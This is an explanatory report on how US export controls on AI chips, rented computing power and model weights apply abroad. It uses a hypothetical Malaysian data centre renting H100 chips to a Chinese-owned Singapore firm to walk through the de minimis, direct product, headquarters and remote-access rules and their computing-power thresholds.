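# How far AI export controls and model-weight rules reach abroad, and who decides

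## What these controls are and why they reach beyond the border

Export controls are laws that require a government's permission to send certain goods, software or know-how to certain countries, companies or uses. The United States has had such controls for decades. Since October 2022 it has used them to limit who can get the chips used to train and run artificial intelligence, and at times it has tried to extend them to the computing power those chips supply and to the AI models themselves. The rules also apply to foreigners outside the United States. Since November 2026, for example, a Malaysian firm has generally needed a licence from Washington to sell a server full of advanced American chips to a neighbour across the street in Kuala Lumpur.

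### The licence, the agency and the statute

The permission comes as an export licence. A glossary from UA Little Rock, an American university, defines this as the document by which an agency authorises the recipient to go ahead with an export "as specified on the application". A licence therefore covers only the deal that the applicant described. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, licenses goods with both civilian and military uses, which under US law include AI chips. Other agencies license other exports; the State Department, for example, handles arms.

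According to a 2025 overview on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' briefings, BIS decides whether a sale needs a licence by looking at what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. A change in any one of these can be enough to make a licence necessary. BIS also announces in advance whether it will lean towards approving or denying an application. It starts from a presumption of denial for advanced chips bound for China and a presumption of approval for many less sensitive destinations, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023).

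BIS gets its power from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which gave export controls a permanent legal basis. Earlier export statutes kept lapsing, and for long stretches presidents ran the controls under an emergency-powers law instead. ECRA's central provision, *Authority of the President* in the U.S. Code, requires the President to control the movement of items under US jurisdiction, "whether by United States persons or by foreign persons". The Secretary of Commerce acts for the President, and BIS writes the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

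BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the part of the EAR on what the rules cover, sets out how far the agency has used its legal authority but expressly does not define the limits of that authority. So a control can be clearly set out in the EAR and still face the objection that Congress never allowed it.

### A data centre in Malaysia

Suppose a Malaysian company owns a data centre in Johor. In 2024 it bought 2,500 H100 chips, which the American company Nvidia designed and a factory in Taiwan made. It needed no licence, because BIS did not then require one for exports to Malaysia and the chips were for a Malaysian buyer. In December 2026 the company wants to keep the chips in Johor but rent 1,000 of them over the internet to a Singapore firm owned by a company with its headquarters in Beijing.

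Deals of this kind became common because Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips appeared free to rent them in nearby countries. A BIS rule of October 2023 required a licence to send the chips to a third country "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but BIS did not spell out whether renting time on them counted. As BIS tightened controls on sales to China, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand climbed into the top ten importers of AI chips, far higher than the size of their economies would suggest, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

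The closest real parallel is Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that runs data centres in Malaysia. It bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Megaspeed denies diverting chips to China.

### Why the rules stay with an item after it leaves

ECRA counts as an export any shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States. Two other terms in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* extend the law abroad. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another; the Malaysian company would make one if it trucked its chips to Singapore. An in-country transfer is a change in an item's user or use within a single foreign country. The Malaysian company would make one if it sold its racks to a local rival, even if the racks never moved.

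The part of that definition about use matters most for the example. Under its November 2026 rule, BIS treats a switch from a permitted use of advanced chips to a forbidden one as an in-country transfer that needs its authorisation. The law firm WilmerHale notes in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that the duty to obtain authorisation falls on whoever possesses the hardware, including an operator that had no part in importing it.

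The EAR covers all items of US origin "wherever located", so they remain covered after resale and regardless of age. It also covers some foreign-made items. Under the foreign direct product rule, these include items made abroad using certain American technology, software or equipment. Foreign-made items containing American parts can also be covered, unless those parts make up a small enough share of the item's value to fall under the de minimis rule.

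Lawyers describe an item within this jurisdiction as "subject to the EAR", which does not by itself mean that the item needs a licence. An ordinary American office printer in Kuala Lumpur is subject to the EAR, but its owner can sell it to almost anyone without asking BIS. A licence is needed only when another part of the regulations requires one for that kind of item, destination, recipient or use. BIS keeps a control list that gives each type of item a code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The code for the most advanced AI chips is 3A090.

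A person can also export without anything crossing a border. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign colleague in the same room, BIS treats that as an export to the colleague's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Lawyers call this a deemed export, and the same idea applies when foreigners share such material with each other abroad.

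A company also can't avoid the controls by setting up in another country. Since the October 2023 rule, BIS's licence requirement for advanced chips has covered companies anywhere if they or their ultimate parent are headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The EAR lists the embargoed countries as Country Group D:5, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS therefore treats the Singapore firm in the example like its Beijing parent for this requirement.

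### Chips, computing power and models

Chips are the easiest of these to police because they are physical objects that few companies can make. Large orders also leave invoices and customs records, and the buildings that house the chips use unusually large amounts of electricity. BIS can check a buyer before granting a licence and visit afterwards to see whether the chips are still there. The US government has reportedly hidden trackers in some shipments.

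Computing power is harder to control, because the customer receives no hardware. In what lawyers call remote access, a user sends data and instructions over a network to chips in someone else's building and gets results back. BIS used to advise that supplying such a service "would not be subject to the EAR", since the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS (2026) presented its November rule as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on physical shipments.

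Under the rule, anyone who sends advanced chips to a data centre anywhere needs a licence if they know that it will give companies in the D:5 or Macau group access to more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance" (TPP), BIS's measure of computing power. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Each H100 therefore counts for roughly 16,000 units, and the 1,000 chips in the Malaysian example come to about 16 million.

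Some controls apply to AI models themselves. A trained model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights, the model's design and enough computing power can run it. Some developers keep the weights private and sell only access over the internet (closed-weight models), while others publish the weights for anyone to download. A government can therefore restrict either the weights or the access. BIS has tried both. A January 2025 rule covered the weights of the most advanced closed-weight models, but BIS never enforced it. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used a letter to the AI company Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to the company's newest models.

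Weights are far easier to copy than chips. Each additional H100 has to be manufactured, and it can work in only one place at a time. Weights are stored as a file, and a model with a trillion of them, at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The copy runs as well as the original, which stays where it was, so the owner may never notice. Once strangers have a copy, no inspector can count how many others exist. A 2026 Mondaq article on the choice between American and Chinese models notes that users can download China's leading open-weight systems and host them anywhere. Alibaba's Qwen family alone has passed a billion downloads.

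Weights still need chips to run on, which gives a government some indirect control over them. When Commerce opened a path in January 2026 for some of Nvidia's H200 chips to reach China, one condition was that cloud companies receiving them commit not to transfer model weights trained on those chips. It is unclear whether anyone could detect a breach.

### Making a rule and enforcing it

International lawyers separate a state's power to make rules about conduct abroad from its power to enforce them there. States often apply their laws to things that happen elsewhere, but their police and inspectors may act on another state's territory only if that state agrees. The Permanent Court of International Justice made this distinction in 1927, after the French steamer *Lotus* collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas and Turkey prosecuted a French officer. It held that a state may not exercise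 its power inside another without a rule that permits it. It also left states wide freedom to apply their own laws to events elsewhere, though lawyers still disagree about how wide that freedom is.

American law can make it an offence for the Malaysian company in Johor to rent out its chips without a licence, but BIS agents cannot go in and disconnect them. The EAR partly reflects this limit. ECRA authorises the Commerce Department to investigate abroad and check on shipments there, and the regulations commit BIS officials to act with due care and, "to the extent possible", consistently with the host country's laws. The regulations also make clear that obeying American rules excuses nobody from local law, and the reverse, so the company has to deal with any conflict between the two.

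Washington can act on things within its own control, above all the next shipment. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule, gives data centres that already supply significant computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". It also warns that governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions and tighter chip licensing, and that their companies may be added to the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties to whom exports need a licence. A Malaysian operator that hopes to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips has a much stronger reason to comply than one that already has all the chips it wants and has no assets or customers in the United States.

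### October 2022 to November 2026

The controls have changed often, and not always in one direction.

- 7 October 2022: BIS releases controls on advanced computing chips, the computers that contain them and chipmaking equipment, which it revises a year later in rules that include *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023).
- October 2023: BIS extends the chip controls to companies with Chinese or other D:5 parents, wherever they operate.
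- 5 December 2024: BIS publishes *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024), bringing more foreign-made chipmaking equipment under the EAR.
- January 2025: the outgoing Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, with a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and for the weights of the most advanced closed models, as Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes.
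- May 2025: BIS, now under President Trump, announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule.
- 31 May 2026: BIS confirms that Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China still fall under the 2023 licence requirement, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5* (2026).
- 12 June 2026: the Commerce Department sends Anthropic its unpublished letter.
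- 19 November 2026: the remote-access rule takes effect. It also adds a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and removes the Diffusion Rule's control on weights, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out.

The most recent of these documents use the term "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of artificial intelligence. Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, directs federal agencies to make this change. The legal definition is still the same, as Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains, so the "advanced SI semiconductors" of the November rule are AI chips.

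### What the Malaysian company has to find out

Before the first login from Singapore, the company's lawyer must answer a series of questions, each of which depends partly on the earlier ones.

1. Are the chips in Johor, made in Taiwan to an American design, subject to the EAR?
2. Does renting out their computing power to the Singapore subsidiary need a licence?
3. If the subsidiary trains a model on the chips and sends the weights to Beijing, does US law cover the weights?
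4. If the subsidiary logs in to an American company's model instead, is that an export?
5. Did Congress authorise BIS to go this far?
6. How much do the interests of Malaysia and Singapore count, under what lawyers call comity, the respect that one country's courts and agencies give to another's laws?
7. What happens if another country's law forbids the company to do what BIS requires?
8. What can the United States actually do to a company in Johor that ignores the rule?
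9. Can the company, or anyone else, get a court to review the control?

The answers to the other questions depend partly on which branch of the US government (the courts, Congress or the executive) should weigh a foreign country's interests against a US control.

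## Working out whether a chip or server abroad is covered

The Malaysian company's lawyer first has to work out whether the EAR covers the chip, because BIS cannot require a licence for it otherwise. The recipient and the destination matter only if the EAR applies.

A chip or server can come under the EAR in four ways. It may be of US origin, which for hardware roughly means made in the United States. It may be in the United States or leave from there, even if it is only passing through. For example, a server built in Taiwan and sent to Brazil through a Miami warehouse is subject to the EAR in Miami. A foreign-made chip or server may also be covered because it contains American parts or because American tools were used to make it.

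### Counting American parts

The de minimis rule limits controlled American content in a foreign-made item to 25 per cent of the item's value for most destinations, including China, and to 10 per cent for a few embargoed countries, such as Cuba.

A part counts as controlled only if it would itself need a licence to go to the same destination as the finished item. BIS's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 734* (2025) sets out the method, which starts with finding the ECCN of each American part. Companies can skip the calculation if the finished item needs no licence for its destination.

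Suppose a company in Penang builds a laboratory test instrument and sells it for $100,000. The instrument contains American signal-processing boards worth $22,000, which would need a licence for China. It also contains American fans, cables and power supplies worth $15,000, which would not. For a sale to China, only the boards count:

$22,000 ÷ $100,000 = 22 per cent

That is under 25 per cent, so the American parts do not bring the instrument under the EAR. If the company switches to boards worth $27,000 and keeps its price, the share rises to 27 per cent and the instrument comes under the EAR. For a sale to Cuba, the fans and cables count too, because the United States requires a licence to send almost anything there. The original instrument's share is then 37 per cent, above the limit of 10 per cent. The company can't bring the share down by inflating its price, since BIS's method uses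 fair market values.

For some goods, the limit on American content is lower or zero. BIS's *De minimis Rules Guidelines* (2015) put it at zero for certain military and satellite parts going to Country Group D:5, so a single American part of that kind was enough to bring a foreign-made product under US export rules.

The de minimis calculation rarely settles whether an AI server is covered. Chips made in a Taiwanese factory generally don't count as American parts, even if an American company designed them, but they usually fall under the direct product rules. A chip covered by those rules stays subject to the EAR after someone builds it into a foreign-made board or server, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Under the November 2026 limits on renting out computing power, a seller who knows of a forbidden use can't rely on the de minimis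 rule.

### Counting American tools

An item with no American parts can still be a "direct product" of American technology. Its maker may work directly from American technology or software, such as American chip-design programs, or use a plant or major piece of plant equipment built from American technology. For example, chips that pass through an American-designed etching machine in a Taiwanese factory can count as direct products, even if a European company designed them.

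There are several direct product rules, and none covers everything made this way. Each adds a condition about the product and another about where it is going or who will get it. In *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), BIS describes the rules as aimed at "specific combinations of items, destinations, end users, or end uses."

Lawyers usually date the first rule to 1959. Its modern version is narrow. The American technology must be sensitive enough that its recipient would have to give a written assurance, a promise not to pass it or its products on to restricted countries. The product must also be on the control list for national security reasons and be going to a country that the United States restricts on those grounds or embargoes, according to the summary in BIS's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)*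 (2024). A foreign factory could therefore use American machines to make ordinary phone chips for a Chinese customer without being covered by the rule.

That became a problem for Washington after it put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on the Entity List in 2019. American suppliers then needed licences to sell to Huawei, but foreign factories could still make its chips with American machines. BIS wrote a direct product rule for Huawei in May 2020 and broadened it that August. It covered products made with far more ordinary American software, technology and equipment, and it no longer required the product itself to be sensitive. Coverage now depended on whether the seller knew that Huawei was buying the item, would use it or would put it into one of its own products.

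BIS soon used the same method against others. It wrote rules for Russia and Belarus within a day of the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and later that year it extended the Huawei approach to Chinese organisations that it linked to advanced computing and weapons of mass destruction, according to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*. BIS marks the organisations covered with a numbered footnote on the Entity List, so a seller has to read the footnotes as well as the names.

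The October 2022 chip controls needed their own direct product rule because foreign factories make many of the chips. This advanced computing rule covers chips under ECCN 3A090, and computers containing them, if their makers used listed American technology, software or equipment. At first it covered only products bound for China or for certain Chinese companies. A companion rule covered a much wider range of goods if they were going into a Chinese supercomputer.

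In December 2024 BIS extended its controls to certain foreign-made chipmaking machines. A machine can be covered if it is itself a direct product of American technology, or if it contains a chip made with American technology. The second condition is easy to meet, because almost any modern machine contains chips and most chip factories use some American equipment. The rule applies only to listed machines going to certain destinations.

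| Rule | What the product must be | Where it must be going |
|---|---|---|
| National security (1959) | A direct product of sensitive US technology, itself on the control list for national security reasons | Countries restricted on national security grounds, or embargoed |
| Huawei (2020) | Almost any direct product of listed US technology, software or equipment | A deal or product in which Huawei has a part |
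| Advanced computing (2022) | A 3A090 chip, or a computer containing one, made with listed US technology, software or equipment | At first China; now anywhere |
| Chipmaking equipment (2024) | Certain machines made with US technology, or containing chips that were | Macau and Country Group D:5 |
| Entity List, footnote 5 (2024) | Certain machines and related items | Deals involving the companies that carry the footnote |

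The third row changed from "China" to "anywhere" in two steps. In October 2023 BIS extended the advanced computing rule to more countries and to companies with D:5 or Macau parents, wherever those companies were. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule made it worldwide. The November 2026 rule repealed most of the Diffusion Rule but kept the worldwide scope, as Morrison Foerster points out. If a Taiwanese factory uses American machines to make a 3A090 chip and ships it to a German university, the chip is therefore subject to the EAR today, although the university needs no licence to receive it.

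For the 2,500 H100s in Johor, the answer to the lawyer's first question is very probably yes. The company can argue otherwise. When the chips left Taiwan in 2024, the advanced computing rule covered only certain destinations and buyers, which did not include Malaysia or a Malaysian buyer, so the chips may have been outside the EAR when the company bought them. But that argument is much weaker for anything the company does with the chips in December 2026 than for the 2024 purchase, because a direct product rule applies to each new reexport or transfer as it happens, and the advanced computing rule now covers transfers in every country.

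### Deciding whether it is an AI chip

Nvidia publishes what its H100 can do, so classifying it is easy. But a factory making a chip to someone else's design may not know how the buyer will package or use it. BIS therefore presumes that certain advanced logic chips are 3A090 data-centre chips unless the factory, or the company that packages them, can show otherwise.

The November 2026 rule made the presumption harder to overcome for chips from some designers. BIS recognises two kinds of trusted designer, "approved" and "authorised". It removed some of the ways of showing that a chip is harmless if the designer has neither status and either the designer or its ultimate parent is in China, another restricted country or one of the five countries the rule added. Factories also now need a licence to ship any chip in the controlled class whose designer has neither status, wherever the chip is going.

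This can catch companies in friendly countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that designers headquartered outside a set of allied countries and Taiwan cannot become authorised, and that Israel is outside the set. An Israeli designer that is not already approved therefore faces immediate disruption.

### Who is the chip for?

Once a chip is subject to the EAR and falls under 3A090, the lawyer looks at the recipient. The headquarters requirement, which covers the Singapore firm because its parent is in Beijing, also covers companies headquartered in Macau or any D:5 country. The D:5 group has 22 members, though most discussion is about China, which for this purpose includes Hong Kong. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists Lebanon and Nicaragua as members, so the Paris office of a Lebanese hosting company needs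 a licence, as a Chinese company's office would.

BIS introduced this requirement in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and it took effect that November. The Diffusion Rule later moved it, for the most powerful chips, into a new worldwide licence requirement. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, some sellers were unsure whether the older requirement still applied, and the uncertainty lasted into 2026.

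BIS made that announcement in a press release. On 12 May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the press release amounted to a rule, which BIS should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. The finding could not force BIS to enforce anything, but it added to the confusion, according to Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*.

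BIS answered on 31 May. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that BIS was still enforcing the 2023 requirement because it predated the Diffusion Rule. The guidance also said that, until further notice, it did not require "bona fide operators" of data centres, a term it did not define, to stop using or servicing chips they already had.

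The words "for an entity" in the 2023 requirement are also disputed. Many companies thought the phrase meant the company receiving the chips. In November 2026 BIS wrote that it had always included a company that buys the chips, directly or through others, even if someone else takes delivery. On this reading, a Chinese company that pays for servers and has them installed at a Malaysian company's site has needed a licence since 2023. BIS applies the same reading to a company that rents most of a data centre's computing power. BIS has advised companies that broke the requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements "contestable".

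### Ownership by a listed company

The Entity List instead names particular companies, and the licence requirement for a listed company often covers everything subject to the EAR, including ordinary goods. Until 2025, a separately incorporated subsidiary was not covered just because its parent was on the list.

BIS changed this on 30 September 2025 with what lawyers call the Affiliates Rule, which extends the restrictions to any foreign company that listed parties own by 50 per cent or more (Dechert, *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal*, 2026). The rule counts indirect holdings and adds separate owners' stakes together, so a firm in Kuala Lumpur is covered if one listed company owns 30 per cent of it and another owns 25 per cent. Besides the Entity List, the rule covers BIS's list of military end users and some people and companies under Treasury sanctions.

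For an AI chip, the headquarters requirement often gives the same answer as the Affiliates Rule, but not always. The Kuala Lumpur firm might have a Malaysian majority owner at the top of a chain of holding companies and still be more than half owned by listed parties once the holdings are added up. The headquarters requirement also applies only to advanced computing items. If the Affiliates Rule were in force, the same firm could need a licence even to buy an American office printer.

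The Affiliates Rule is not in force. BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, after a trade agreement between the United States and China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension through 10 January 2027 without withdrawing or changing the rule. BIS gave no substantive reason. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that the date matches the extended trade truce, under which China suspended export restrictions on rare earth minerals. Unless BIS acts before then, the rule will take effect again when the suspension ends. A deal that closes in December 2026 may then be lawful without a licence, while a delivery to the same buyer in late January 2027 needs one.

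### Where is the chip going?

Before 19 November 2026, sending advanced chips to about 40 countries required a licence regardless of the buyer, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). Most of these countries are in D:1, D:4 or D:5, three of BIS's groups of concern. The list leaves out some countries in those groups that BIS also places in its groups of close partners. The November rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because, according to BIS, chips sent there are more likely than usual to end up with forbidden users. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

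The licence requirement for the five applies whatever the chips are for. A Malaysian hospital group that wants a rack of H200s to read X-rays needs a licence just as a cloud company does. BIS decides each application case by case and considers, among other things, how well the buyer's government controls exports and how far it cooperates with BIS on enforcement, so the hospital's chances depend partly on the Malaysian government.

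Recipients with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt. An American cloud company's data centre in Johor can therefore receive H200s without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor there has to apply. In return, the supplier must report to BIS every month. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists the required contents, including each party and its parent, the type and number of chips, their computing power and the date of each shipment. The exemption covers only the five-country requirement, so an American operator that rents computing power to Chinese customers still faces the separate November limits.

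The United Arab Emirates has its own arrangement. Most shipments of covered chips to the country need a licence, but BIS reviews applications with a presumption of approval, and shipments to buyers on a pre-approved list need no licence.

### H200s for China

For sales to China, the main question is whether BIS will grant a licence, rather than whether one is needed. Until January 2026, BIS's default was to refuse licences for advanced chips. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then introduced case-by-case review for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200.

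A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 has a TPP of 15,832, and AMD's MI325X is just under the limit at 20,919. Nvidia's newer B200 is well over the limit, at about 36,000.

Baker McKenzie (2026) sets out the conditions. The seller must certify that the exports won't delay orders from American customers, and that the total computing power of the product it ships to China and Macau will be no more than half of what it ships to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before they leave. The buyer must screen the chips' users, including remote ones.

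Case-by-case review is available only for exports from the United States to buyers in China or Macau. On the day BIS issued the policy, President Trump imposed a 25 per cent tariff on such chips when they enter the United States on their way to foreign customers. A Taiwanese-made H200 must therefore enter the United States, incur the tariff and undergo testing before its sale to China can qualify for case-by-case review. If the seller ships the same chip directly from Taiwan to Shanghai, BIS presumes it will refuse a licence. The policy kept the same presumption for sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries.

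### One H200 from Taiwan to Penang

For example, in December 2026 a distributor in Taiwan might want to sell an H200 to a company in Penang whose parent is headquartered in Shenzhen. A Taiwanese factory made the chip with American machines.

1. The chip is not of US origin, because the factory is in Taiwan.
2. It is not in the United States and will not pass through.
3. The distributor is selling a bare chip with no American parts in it, so the de minimis calculation gives zero.
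4. It is a 3A090 chip made with American equipment, and the advanced computing rule now applies worldwide. The chip is subject to the EAR.
5. The buyer's ultimate parent is in China, so the sale needs a licence.
6. The chip is going to Malaysia, so it needs a licence for that reason as well, and the exemption for American companies doesn't help.
7. BIS will presume that it should refuse. The January policy does not apply, because the chip is leaving from Taiwan and the buyer is not in China.

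The number of American parts does not affect the result, because the chip is already covered under step 4. A different buyer or route would change the result, as this table shows for the same H200, assuming nobody rents out its computing power.

| Buyer | Route | Licence needed? | How BIS reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen company's subsidiary in Penang | Taiwan to Malaysia | Yes, because of the parent and the destination | Presumption of denial |
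| Shenzhen company's subsidiary in Munich | Taiwan to Germany | Yes, because of the parent | Presumption of denial |
| Malaysian-owned company | Taiwan to Malaysia | Yes, since 19 November 2026 | Case by case |
| American company's subsidiary in Penang | Taiwan to Malaysia | No, but the supplier must report | None |
| German-owned company | Taiwan to Germany | No | None |
| Shenzhen company | Taiwan to China | Yes | Presumption of denial |
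| Shenzhen company | Taiwan to the United States, then China | Yes | Case by case, if the conditions are met |

The third row would apply to the Johor company if it bought more chips today. WilmerHale notes that a shipment already on its way when the November rule appeared could go ahead under the old rules if it arrived within 30 days, so Malaysian buyers have until about 19 December.

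## Working out whether renting out computing power abroad is covered

The Malaysian company must also work out whether it needs a licence to rent 1,000 of its H100s to the Singapore firm. Since 19 November 2026, that has depended mainly on section 744.24 of the EAR, which BIS created in its remote-access rule (RIN 0694-AK50 in the Federal Register). Before then, the company could have cited BIS's advice that renting out computing power is not an export.

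BIS first gave that advice in a January 2009 advisory opinion, a letter to a company on how the EAR applies to a particular case. In 2011 it added that a cloud provider makes no deemed export when one of its foreign administrators sees controlled technology that a customer has stored with the provider. BIS reaffirmed the 2009 position in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Cloud companies built their compliance policies on these letters.

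The letters dealt with the service but did not settle what a data centre may do with the chips, which remain subject to the EAR after delivery.

### How a login becomes a transfer

In November 2026 BIS attached the licence requirement to the hardware, rather than declaring that renting out computing power is an export. The duty therefore falls on whoever ships or transfers chips knowing that a data centre will give restricted companies (those in the D:5 or Macau group) access above the 12,000,000 TPP threshold.

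For a new shipment this is simple, because the seller applies for a licence before the chips leave. But the chips in Johor have been there since 2024 and are staying there. BIS covers them by treating a change of use as an in-country transfer. They now serve permitted customers. If the company gives the Singapore firm access above the threshold, BIS counts that as a change to a forbidden use, and the company needs a licence first. Anyone who buys the data centre in 2028 would have the same duty.

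All this depends on treating a new customer as a new use. BIS has some support for that in older practice, since export agencies have long considered what a machine does after delivery. If a factory buys a machine tool to make car parts and then makes missile parts with it, the use has changed. But the chips in Johor run whatever customers send them, both before and after the Singapore firm logs in, so arguably only the customer has changed. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has clear authority for all of the rule, partly because the agency had backed a bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it power over remote access.

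### Counting to 12 million

The rule covers the chips in ECCN 3A090, apart from high-bandwidth memory, and the computers in ECCN 4A090 that contain them. It also covers related software and technology, as well as products that BIS lists elsewhere for another reason, such as servers with encryption features, if they contain such chips. The data centre can be in any foreign country, so an operator in Frankfurt has to do the same calculation as one in Johor.

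To work out a chip's TPP, BIS takes the number of multiply-and-add steps that the chip can do each second, in trillions, doubles it, and multiplies by the length in bits of the numbers involved. An H100 doing 8-bit arithmetic manages about 1,979 trillion operations a second when multiplications and additions count separately, which gives:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

A data centre may therefore give restricted companies access to up to 757 H100s, which total 11,984,824, without needing a licence under this rule. One more chip brings the total to 12,000,656, which is over the limit. The 1,000 chips in the example total 15,832,000, so the Malaysian company needs a licence.

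Newer chips use up the allowance much faster. National Law Review (2026) worked out how much of each common product it takes to pass the threshold:

| Hardware | TPP of each unit | Units needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 chips, or 95 eight-chip servers |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 chips |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 chips |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 chips |
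| Nvidia GB200 rack (72 B200s) | 2,592,000 | 5 racks |
| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 B300s) | 3,888,000 | 4 racks |

The threshold is low by the standards of earlier rules. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26,900,000 TPP of chips a year without a licence, more than twice the threshold. In May 2025 BIS had told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, and 95 H100 servers draw only about one megawatt.

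Read literally, the threshold also doesn't depend on how long the chips are rented. A customer that rents 760 H100s for a weekend goes over it, while one that rents 757 all year stays under it despite doing far more computing. Commenters may raise this with BIS during the public comment period, which is open until 19 January 2027.

An operator also can't get under the threshold by splitting a customer's chips between "linked data centers". Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access* (2026) quotes the definition, which covers sites networked to "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole". A digital connection between the sites is enough. If the Malaysian company runs 400 H100s in Johor and 400 in Penang as one system and rents them all to the Singapore firm, the rental needs a licence because the two sites together provide 12,665,600 TPP. Each site's 6,332,800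 TPP would not need one on its own.

Many cloud companies connect their sites, if only to back up data. The definition joins its three features with "and", so a site that only stores backups for another may fall outside it. If a company moves customers' work to wherever chips are free, its sites probably fall within it. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider moving the computing power they sell to restricted companies into separate facilities.

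It is less clear whether computing power rented by different restricted companies counts together. If a Shenzhen company's subsidiary rents 400 H100s in Johor and an unrelated Beijing company's subsidiary rents another 400, neither passes the threshold alone. WilmerHale describes the count as the access that "companies within the IFR's scope" receive at the site, which suggests adding the two amounts. Katten advises operators to track computing power for each customer group. A cautious operator would also track the combined total.

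### Customers who work for someone else

The Singapore firm is an easy case because its ultimate parent is in Beijing. BIS also wrote the rule to cover indirect access, so whether it applies may depend on someone other than the customer who signs the contract.

If a Singaporean-owned AI developer in Singapore rents 800 H100s in Johor to train a model for a carmaker in Shenzhen, the data centre needs a licence because the computing power is for the carmaker. This applies even if nobody in China ever logs in to the chips. Katten reads the rule as covering customers that train models for restricted companies, take part in that training or provide models to them. Jones Day reads it the same way in *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

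The part about providing models could apply broadly. If the same developer trains a model for its own purposes and later supplies it to a bank in Beijing, the data centre may have provided computing power for the bank. Suppose the bank's version accounted for a tenth of the work done on the 800 chips. If all 800 count, the data centre is over the threshold, and if only a tenth do, it is far below it. Operators have little guidance on this, and some will refuse customers who sell models to China. Controls on chips would then restrict the supply of models, although the same rule abolished the direct control on model weights.

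BIS also expects a data centre to look beyond a customer's headquarters and parent company and find out whether people in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly own or control the customer. BIS says this will stop companies from escaping the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". For example, an investor in Shanghai might control a Singapore start-up that has no parent company. The data centre would have to discover the investor and then decide whether the start-up is a restricted company.

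BIS requires no licence for computing power that serves only a "commercial recommender system", the software with which a shop or video app chooses what to show each user. BIS reasoned that these systems "do not pose the same national security threat", although they run on the same chips. To qualify for the exclusion, the system must only rank, filter or suggest existing products, services or content, and the supplier must report the customer, the computing power and its own checks to BIS. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) notes that the exclusion does not extend to systems that incorporate generative models, so a video app that also uses the chips to write captions would lose it.

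Even a pure recommender system may not be excluded. Katten found that the explanation BIS published with the rule contradicts the exclusion, because under it operators serving such systems may continue for 90 days and then need a licence. The regulation ought to prevail over the explanation, but Katten tells clients to confirm with BIS before relying on the exclusion.

### What a seller has to know

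A seller needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the forbidden use, which under the EAR includes being aware that the use is highly probable. In practice, BIS has made it hard for sellers to claim they did not know.

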